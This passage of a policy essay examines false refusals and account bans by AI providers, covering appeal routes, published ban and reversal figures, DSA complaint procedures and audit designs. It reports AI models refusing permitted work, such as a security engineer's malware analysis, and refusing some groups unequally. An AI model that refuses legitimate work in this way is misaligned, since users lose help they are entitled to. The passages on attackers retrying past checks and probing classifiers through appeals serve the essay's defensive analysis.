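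Jokes show the limits of this test. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) asked five models for jokes told by a member of one group about another, then swapped the groups. Four of the models refused, on average, 52% of the time when a software engineer joked about a janitor and 22% of the time when the janitor joked about the engineer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal rates for rich people mocking the poor and for the reverse differed by 67.5 percentage points.

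Many people think mocking the less powerful is worse, so they wouldn't consider the two jokes equivalent. Kim and colleagues object that the models treat some groups as inherently weak and others as inherently malicious. Both positions are reasonable for jokes, because the speaker's identity can change a joke's meaning. The user's identity doesn't matter in the same way for malware analysis, since a file does the same thing whoever uploads it.

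### Reporting false refusals by group

In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI writes that people need to be able to "identify, question, and address fairness concerns". A user who sees only her own refusals can't identify a gap between groups, so the provider would have to publish refusal rates for each group.

An audit of whether restrictions fall equally would first have to count every form of restriction. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) points out that tests of bias usually examine the content of answers, so they miss refusals, delays and rerouting. Reviewers would then need to decide which requests the provider's rules allowed, without knowing who had sent them. To calculate a rate, they would have to sample answered requests as well as refused ones. They would need about 370 permitted requests from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between restriction rates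 of 2% and 6%. If the rates were 2% and 2.5%, they would need about 14,000 from each, which may be impossible for a small group.

The provider would also have to know who belongs to which group. It could guess from names, languages or past conversations, but the guesses would often be wrong, and many people would resent a company inferring their religion or ethnicity. Asking users is more honest but creates a sensitive database that someone could steal, or that the provider might later use to decide whom to trust. An outside body could hold the answers instead, match them to refusal records and publish totals only for groups large enough to keep individuals anonymous. Even then, people who distrust the provider might not take part, and they may be the ones it refuses most often.

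Experiments with invented users avoid the privacy problem, and a provider could run them before every release. They would catch an assistant that treats the same request differently depending on who sends it, but not a topic rule that mainly affects one group. To detect such a rule, a provider could start by comparing users by less sensitive categories, such as language, occupation and employer size. Those would be enough to show whether engineers at small firms wait longer for verification, or fail to get it more often, than engineers at large ones.

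## What would a fair appeal look like?

An audit might show that a provider blocks engineers at small firms too often, but this engineer would still need an appeal to get her analysis. *User Appeals*, published by TSPA, a professional association for people who moderate online content, explains that appeals also give users a voice and show companies how well people understand their rules.

She might be appealing the block on her file, a mark against her account (such as a warning, suspension or ban), or the rule itself. Each appeal needs different evidence. A reviewer can tell from one message whether the provider's policy allows malware analysis, but may have to read weeks of her work to decide whether a ban was right. No reviewer could decide from her conversations whether a classifier should stop 9,990 honest people to catch ten attackers.

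### Asking the assistant again

The obvious response to a refusal is to explain and ask again. The engineer could write that she found the program on a colleague's laptop and only wants to remove it. If the refusal came from a misunderstanding, this may be enough.

A user who is refused can add context and ask again, but this is a weak form of appeal. The same model decides under the same rules, it can't check what the user has added, and it can't overrule a classifier.

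Unlimited retries also favour people who keep trying. If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past a check on each independent attempt, ten attempts give a 65% chance of getting through at least once. The engineer will probably give up sooner, because she has other work to do.

A second reviewer needs something the first one lacked, such as more time, better judgement or evidence about the sender. A reviewer who sees only her message sees exactly what the other 9,999 people sent, so any reason to unblock her is a reason to unblock them all. Unblocking everyone may be right if the provider's policy already allows the request. Otherwise she has to either challenge the rule or supply evidence that an attacker would find hard to fake, such as confirmation from her employer.

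### What providers offer now

Users can report a blocked request to OpenAI with a thumbs-down button, where one is available. The feedback helps the company improve its systems but doesn't immediately lift checks on an account. If the systems repeatedly block clearly benign or authorised work, the user can contact support with the exact notice, the model, the time and a short description of the task. OpenAI doesn't promise a decision by a set time. It also asks users to leave out proprietary data, which protects the engineer's firm but may leave support staff without the file that caused the block.

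The rules for accounts are more developed. OpenAI writes in *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) that it "may notify" users of the reasons for enforcement, "may reassess" after an appeal, and will reverse the action if the appeal succeeds. It asks people with deactivated accounts to appeal through the link in their notification email, or through an online form if they can't access the email. In its report on 2024, OpenAI said that it generally gave users with terminated accounts a chance to appeal and that a human agent reviewed those appeals.

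Banned users can log in to Anthropic to reach an appeal form. People who have received a warning can contest it by email, and members of a suspended organisation can click a button to request a review. Banned users can also delete their accounts and export their data, though Anthropic may limit the export depending on the violation. Data export is a useful safeguard because a person who loses an appeal may still keep months of work.

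In a case closely resembling the engineer's, OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" over reverse engineering, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026). Eleven days later it restored the account, apologised, and said it had never prohibited reverse engineering. The correction was welcome, but a process that takes eleven days would be no use against a seven-day restriction.

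On November 8, 2026, many people reported losing their ChatGPT accounts without warning. In *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026), the newspaper 每日经济新闻 reported that OpenAI's support staff pointed users to the usual appeal routes without explaining the bans, and that the company had not published the number of accounts banned. Reports collected by 机器之心 suggest that many of the accounts belonged to people who resold or shared access, so the bans may have had little to do with protecting third parties. Some of those affected said they had neither resold nor shared access.

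Another dispute shows what can go wrong when a company treats its decision on an appeal as final. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a post on OpenAI's forum, Madbaron (2026) described appealing a ban at once and receiving what looked like an automatic rejection. Madbaron understood that OpenAI later restored the accounts of people who had waited, while those who had already lost an appeal stayed locked out. An OpenAI employee replied that the company had banned the account a day before the mass suspension of July 5 and that a specialised team had reviewed the case manually. The employee also confirmed that support could not reopen a final decision.

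Outsiders can't tell which version is right. But elsewhere on the forum, in *Account Deactivated*, OpenAI staff acknowledged to rvarella that a known problem had wrongly deactivated some accounts. A company that can suspend many people by mistake needs to be able to reopen appeals it has already rejected. It should look for everyone the mistake affected, including people who appealed before the company found it.

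### Why ban figures don't reveal the error rate

Anthropic publishes more about its bans than most people would guess from its notices. The latest figures come from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and the earlier rows come from the editions published in January 2026 and August 2025. The percentages are calculated from the rounded totals.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals as a share of appeals | Reversals as a share of bans |
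|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. These totals are consistent with Anthropic making more mistakes, reviewing appeals more carefully, or undoing one bad batch of bans.

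The appeal figures also can't show how often Anthropic bans people wrongly. In the latest period there were only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans, and the people who appeal are unlikely to be typical of everyone banned. A fraudster with fifty accounts may just open another, while someone who needs an account for work has a strong reason to contest the ban. Others may never notice the ban or think an appeal is pointless.

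If the 10.6% success rate for appeals applied to all 11.4 million bans, about 1.2 million would have been mistakes. If the only mistakes were the ones Anthropic reversed, there would have been 42,000. The true number could fall outside this range, because reviewers can reject good appeals and believe dishonest ones.

The published totals also combine bans imposed on different grounds. Anthropic bans people for breaking its usage policy, breaching its terms of service, or signing up from an unsupported country. A ban based on where someone lives is not evidence of how well the company identifies attackers.

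OpenAI's figures are harder to find. Its *Trust & transparency* page has totals for government data requests and child safety reports, but not for bans or appeals. The company reports complaints from EU users in separate data files. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts some warnings as suspensions of service, so readers can't tell from the suspension total in those files how many people lost access.

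A random audit would be much more informative because it would include people who never appealed. Suppose Anthropic had experienced reviewers check 1,000 randomly chosen bans, and they found that 100 were wrong. The estimated error rate would be 10%, give or take about two percentage points. At 15 minutes per ban, the audit would take 250 hours of work.

### Complaints inside the company

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms a right to complain to the company and then to take the dispute to an outside body. Prighter's *Internal complaint-handling system* reproduces Article 20, which covers the company's own process. When a platform removes users' content or suspends their account on the grounds that they posted something illegal or against its terms, they have at least six months to complain, electronically and free of charge. The platform must explain its decision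 on the complaint, and must reverse the removal or suspension without undue delay if the complaint shows it was unwarranted. Qualified staff must supervise these decisions, which the platform may not fully automate.

Software could still sort complaints, find the relevant policy and draft an answer. But a company probably can't comply by having one classifier confirm another's decision while an employee occasionally looks at a dashboard.

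Users who appeal moderation decisions often win. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions users had appealed internally. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 and finds that platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints with a disclosed outcome. The rate was 9.6% at YouTube, 46.2% at TikTok and 93.5% at the shopping site SHEIN.

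Comparing Anthropic's 10.6% with these rates doesn't show much, because a shop that reinstates a product listing and an AI company that reinstates a banned account are correcting different kinds of decision. A high rate may also reflect poor first decisions, generous reviewers or both. The platforms' reporting is unreliable too. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked other parts of the reports from eight large platforms and found problems at every one. YouTube, for example, reported 47 million users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents.

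### Disputes outside the company

Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The platform normally pays. The body's decision isn't binding, though the platform has to engage in good faith.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the largest recent caseload. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the centre received more than 24,000 disputes and made over 10,200 decisions, which took 65 days on average. It could review the content in almost 3,000 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. In the other 7,378, the platform didn't supply the content, so the centre decided for the user by default.

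These defaults can make outside review look more successful than it is. Maynard found that 85.5% of outside decisions in the second half of 2025 went against the platform. The equivalent figure at Appeals Centre Europe would be 88% with defaults and 59% without them.

The process works worst for account suspensions, the cases most like a banned engineer's. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, but platforms supplied the content in fewer than 150. Some said they couldn't find it. Others sent only the text of the user's profile, which hardly helps a reviewer decide whether a particular post broke the rules. The centre overturned 35% of the suspensions it could review.

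Winning doesn't guarantee a remedy either. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that TikTok's final handling of disputed content matched the recommendations of User Rights, another certified body, in almost 90% of cases, but Meta's did in only about 13%. Some of these researchers work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the system's growth, though the Meta figure is unlikely to help promote it.

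The engineer probably couldn't use the procedures in Articles 20 and 21 for a refused answer. Both cover the same kinds of restriction as the duty to give a statement of reasons, which doesn't clearly extend to refusals. They also bind fewer companies than that duty does. Husovec (2024), in *Fair Moderation Process*, explains that they apply only to medium-sized and larger online platforms, which make users' material available to the public. A shared chat fits that description much better than a private one.

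OpenAI accepts that users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act, and Anthropic says that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the Act. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU* (2026) describes the extra duties that come with ChatGPT's designation, and none of them gives individual users a right to appeal a refusal. Appeals Centre Europe lists only social media services among those it covers.

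### Do appeals make decisions seem fairer?

Offering an appeal may do little to change how people feel about a decision. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) describes a large online experiment on appeals against automated moderation. Participants rated how fair, accountable and trustworthy they found the decisions, and how much control they felt they had. None of the appeal designs improved these ratings compared with having no appeal.

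The appeals themselves suggest one explanation. Many people objected not only to the particular decision but also to the purpose of moderating content, the use of automation, or inconsistency across the whole system. If a form's question is "Was this decision correct?", the engineer has no good place to say that the classifier correctly followed a bad rule. The experiment tested perceptions rather than how many mistakes appeals correct, so it doesn't show that appeals are useless.

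Poor appeals may also leave some groups worse off. *'Dysfunctional' appeals and failures of algorithmic justice* (Are, 2025) examined the experiences of people who had lost content or accounts on Instagram and TikTok, including activists, sex educators and sex workers. It found that loopholes in the platforms' automated appeals left room for discrimination. If the software reviewing an appeal has the same blind spot as the software that made the decision, it will misjudge the same people again.

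### The UN criteria

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, set a more demanding standard. They aren't legally binding, but under them companies should provide or take part in processes for raising grievances without going to court. Principle 31 lists eight criteria for these processes, and the right-hand column applies them to AI assistants.

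| Criterion | What it could mean for an AI provider |
|---|---|
| Legitimate | People trust the process, and the team that gets credit for bans doesn't control appeals. |
| Accessible | Every notice links to the appeal, and users can write in their own language. |
| Predictable | Users know the steps, the likely waiting time and the possible outcomes. |
| Equitable | Users get enough information and help to make their case. |
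| Transparent | The provider reports progress to the user and publishes results for each type of restriction. |
| Rights-compatible | The outcome and any remedy respect human rights, including free expression and privacy. |
| A source of continuous learning | Repeated reversals lead the provider to reconsider the rule. |
| Based on engagement and dialogue | The provider consults affected users about how the process should work. |

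The current routes are reasonably accessible, since Anthropic and OpenAI both have a free appeal form. They are less predictable. Anthropic warns that replies are taking longer than normal but doesn't say how long that is, and OpenAI promises to respond as promptly as possible. Neither statement helps a user who has to tell a client when a job will be finished.

The fairness of an appeal depends heavily on the notice, because users can't answer an accusation if the provider doesn't tell them which conversation or rule it concerns. A provider could meet every other criterion on paper and still leave the engineer to guess what she is accused of.

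### Who should take the second look?

A different model could review a refusal within seconds, and it could spend more computing time on the request than a classifier that screens every message. It would be good at catching obvious mistakes, such as blocking a spreadsheet request from a user who had worked with malware the week before. But it must not simply copy the first system's score. The provider should test it on cases the first system got wrong, since two models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

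A human reviewer can notice an unusual situation, phone an employer or decide that a permanent ban is too harsh. Human review is slower, though, and a tired employee with thirty seconds per case may simply approve the software's decision. The reviewer should have had no part in the original decision and should have the time and authority to change it. The reply should tell the user whether a person reviewed the case.

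Audits of randomly chosen refusals cover people who never complain. If reviewers found that 300 of 1,000 blocked malware requests were allowed under the policy, the provider would know that roughly 30% of such blocks were false refusals. The audit wouldn't help individual users unless the provider also contacted those in the sample, so audits can only supplement appeals.

An ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints against an organisation, would be better placed to examine a rule. The ombudsman could gather thousands of similar complaints, inspect the classifier's threshold in confidence and ask why the provider rejected a milder one. A body like Appeals Centre Europe mainly checks whether a platform followed its own policies, although it also considers human rights when applying them. It might not help an engineer who lost because of a badly designed policy.

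Meta's Oversight Board is the closest large example. Douek (2024), in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, credits it with gaining meaningful independence, exposing opaque processes inside Meta and bringing about real reforms, though her title makes clear that she doubts its wider promise. Such a board can change a policy for millions of people, but it takes too few cases to clear a queue of 398,000 appeals.

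All of these methods have to deal with a bias towards refused users, which social media appeals can partly avoid. A person can report a hateful post that a platform has left up and then challenge the platform's refusal to remove it. Such disputes made up 39% of Appeals Centre Europe's eligible cases, and the centre ruled against the platform in 63% of those it could review. A pensioner whose savings are at risk can't contest an AI assistant's answer that helped an attacker, because she never sees the conversation. If only refused users appeal, a provider that learns from its reversals will keep loosening its rules. Audits should therefore also cover answered requests, and an ombudsman should have a duty to consider third parties.

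### Matching the procedure to the stakes

The *Mathews v. Eldridge* factors (stakes, avoidable error and cost) help decide how much review each restriction deserves. Invented figures show why one procedure won't suit every restriction.

Suppose a 15-minute human review costs $10. If a refusal costs the engineer $20 worth of time and one appeal in four succeeds, human review would save her at most $5 on average. A ban might cost her $2,000 in lost work, so at a success rate of 10.6%, reviewing it would be worth about $212. These sums leave out the harm from letting attackers back in, which could justify a more careful review but not skipping it.

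| Restriction | Suitable review | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| One refusal | A different automated system checks the request again, and staff audit a random sample. | About a minute |
| Seven-day loss of a model | A person reviews the activity and can lift all or part of the restriction. | One working day |
| Ban | A person who didn't impose the ban reviews it and gives reasons, followed by outside review if the user asks. | One week for the provider's decision |

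The time limits are judgement calls, but they should depend on how quickly the harm occurs. When the engineer appeals a refusal, an afternoon's delay removes most of what she could gain. If she loses access to a model for seven days, each day of waiting removes a seventh of the possible remedy.

If the same check stops the engineer every week, she should get more than the first row lists. A person should look at the pattern, and might then invite her to apply for trusted access or correct a classifier that has flagged her ordinary work as an attack.

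If it would be dangerous to wait for the engineer's side before imposing a ban, the provider could first block only the risky activity. During the appeal, she might lose help with malware but keep access to her documents and ordinary coding work. The provider should also preserve the conversations behind the ban. Husovec makes a similar point about platforms, which must keep disputed material long enough to restore it.

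Appeals against the rule itself need a separate route, since a support agent can't change a classifier's threshold. A provider could commit to reviewing any rule if, say, more than 30% of appeals involving it succeed in a month, and to publishing its decision. Users could also object to a rule without claiming a mistake in their own case. For example, an engineer could accept that the classifier applied the rule correctly but argue that the rule stops too many defenders.

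### Cost, abuse and privacy

Human review of ban appeals seems manageable even at the scale where companies often call it impossible. If every one of Anthropic's 398,000 appeals took 15 minutes, reviewers would need 99,500 hours, or about 125 people working 800 hours each over six months. At $40 an hour, their time would cost about $4 million. Hard cases would take longer, but a company that bans 11.4 million accounts in half a year can plan for the appeals that follow.

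If a provider refused ten million requests a day and users contested 1% of those refusals, five-minute human reviews would take more than 8,300 hours every day. The provider would need over 1,000 people working eight-hour shifts to review decisions that often matter only for an afternoon. Cost is therefore a good reason to automate the review of refusals, but not of bans.

Providers can also cut the number of weak appeals. *AppealMod* (2023) describes a tool for Reddit that asked banned users for more information before a moderator considered their appeal. In a randomised trial, moderators had to look at only about 30% of the initial appeals but granted roughly the same number as before. A few relevant questions may therefore deter insincere appellants but few deserving ones. A long form could also discourage people who are busy or writing in a second language, so a provider should check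 who gives up.

Attackers will appeal too. They might use the process to find out how the classifier works, or flood it with complaints to delay everyone else. A provider can limit repeat appeals on the same request, keep a record of earlier claims and withhold the exact features that raised the classifier's score. It doesn't have to grant an appeal just because the user's story is plausible.

Penalties for misusing appeals need more care. OpenAI warns that misuse of its complaints process may lead to action. Maynard counted 1.65 million suspensions that platforms imposed in half a year for manifestly unfounded complaints, about 1.5 million of them at YouTube. Under Article 23 of the Digital Services Act, a platform that imposes such a suspension stops processing the person's complaints for a period, after a warning. Someone who loses an honest appeal shouldn't be treated like someone who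 sends hundreds of false ones, especially if the original notice was too vague to answer properly.

Privacy is a harder constraint because a reviewer who can't see the evidence can do little more than trust the first decision. The engineer's conversation might contain her employer's code, and someone else's might contain medical details. For a single refusal, the provider could let the user choose between a fully automated check and human review of only the blocked exchange. For a ban, staff may need to see more, but they can still review only the activity behind the decision and record who opened it. If the engineer's employer forbids her to share the suspicious file with a human reviewer, she should be able to submit a description and her employer's confirmation instead, knowing that the reviewer will have less evidence.
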